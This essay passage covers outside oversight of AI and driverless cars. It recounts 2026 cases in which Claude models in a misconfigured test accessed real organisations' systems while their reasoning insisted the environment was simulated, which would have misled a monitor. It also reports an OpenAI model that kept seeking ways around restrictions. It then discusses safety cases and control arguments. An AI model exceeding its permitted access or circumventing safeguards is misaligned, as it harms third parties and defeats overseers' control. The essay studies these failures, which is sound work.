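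A company can act faster than a regulator because it sees its own data first, and Waymo restricted its cars quickly. But Waymo also decided when its fix was good enough. Someone outside the company, who doesn't lose revenue during a pause, should be able to overrule that decision.

The outside authority also needs measures short of a ban. Until 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now limit the fleet's size, where, when and how fast the cars drive, and in what weather. The company can submit data on its fix and ask the DMV to lift a restriction.

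### What the monitors missed in two cases

Two accounts that AI companies published in 2026 show how assumptions can fail unnoticed. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in cybersecurity tests. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so safety depended heavily on keeping the test environment isolated.

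Someone could easily have checked this assumption from outside the test, before every run, by seeing whether the machine could reach the internet. Instead, Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August.

It is much harder to observe whether a model really believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it judged that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it. A monitor that read this reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. In Anthropic's tests on these cases, its new live monitors reliably caught the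 behaviour. A monitor that checks whether a system is connected to the outside world should rely on the network itself, not on what the model writes about it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. These failures appeared during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured them, and had in effect assumed that a blocked model gives up.

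OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

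The pause worked because few people were using the model and OpenAI could withdraw it. The replays are weaker evidence, since they test the safeguards against failures the company already knew about. KataGo's defences also did well against known attacks and then failed against new ones. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines assumptions, evidence and reasoning into one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. In this framework, developers define the system and its setting, list unacceptable outcomes, and justify their claims about the setting. They then assess the risk from each part of the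 system and from the parts acting together.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, each of which can fail for different reasons.

| Argument | Main claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | New tools or training that make it more capable |
| Control | Existing safeguards prevent a catastrophe | A misconfiguration, or a way around the safeguards |
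| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but behaves as intended | Unfamiliar situations, or good behaviour only during tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Advisers that turn out to be unreliable |

Under Clymer and colleagues' proposal, a safety case covers a fixed deployment window, and extending the window requires a new assessment. Auditors should keep checking the safety case and revoke approval as soon as evidence invalidates it.

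Companies and regulators have started to use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute has published sketches for particular arguments, and the 2025 sketch based on debate is part of this work. California now requires a safety case for driverless cars. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it removed "completed" from the definition because companies must keep refining the document throughout the system's life.

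Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Aviation engineers identify hazards first and then design the aircraft to reduce them. Tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision to deploy.

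Their criticism is stronger on design than on what happens after deployment, because Clymer and colleagues' proposal already includes monitoring, reassessment and revocation. In an ordinary hazard analysis of Anthropic's tests, engineers would have asked what could happen if the network isolation failed. They could have answered without predicting how a model would reason about a simulation, and the answer could have led them to add a second barrier. Hazard analysis is less complete for a general agent than for an aircraft, because nobody can list everything the agent might do. But engineers can list the ways it can reach the outside world, and decide before deployment what should happen if each restriction fails.
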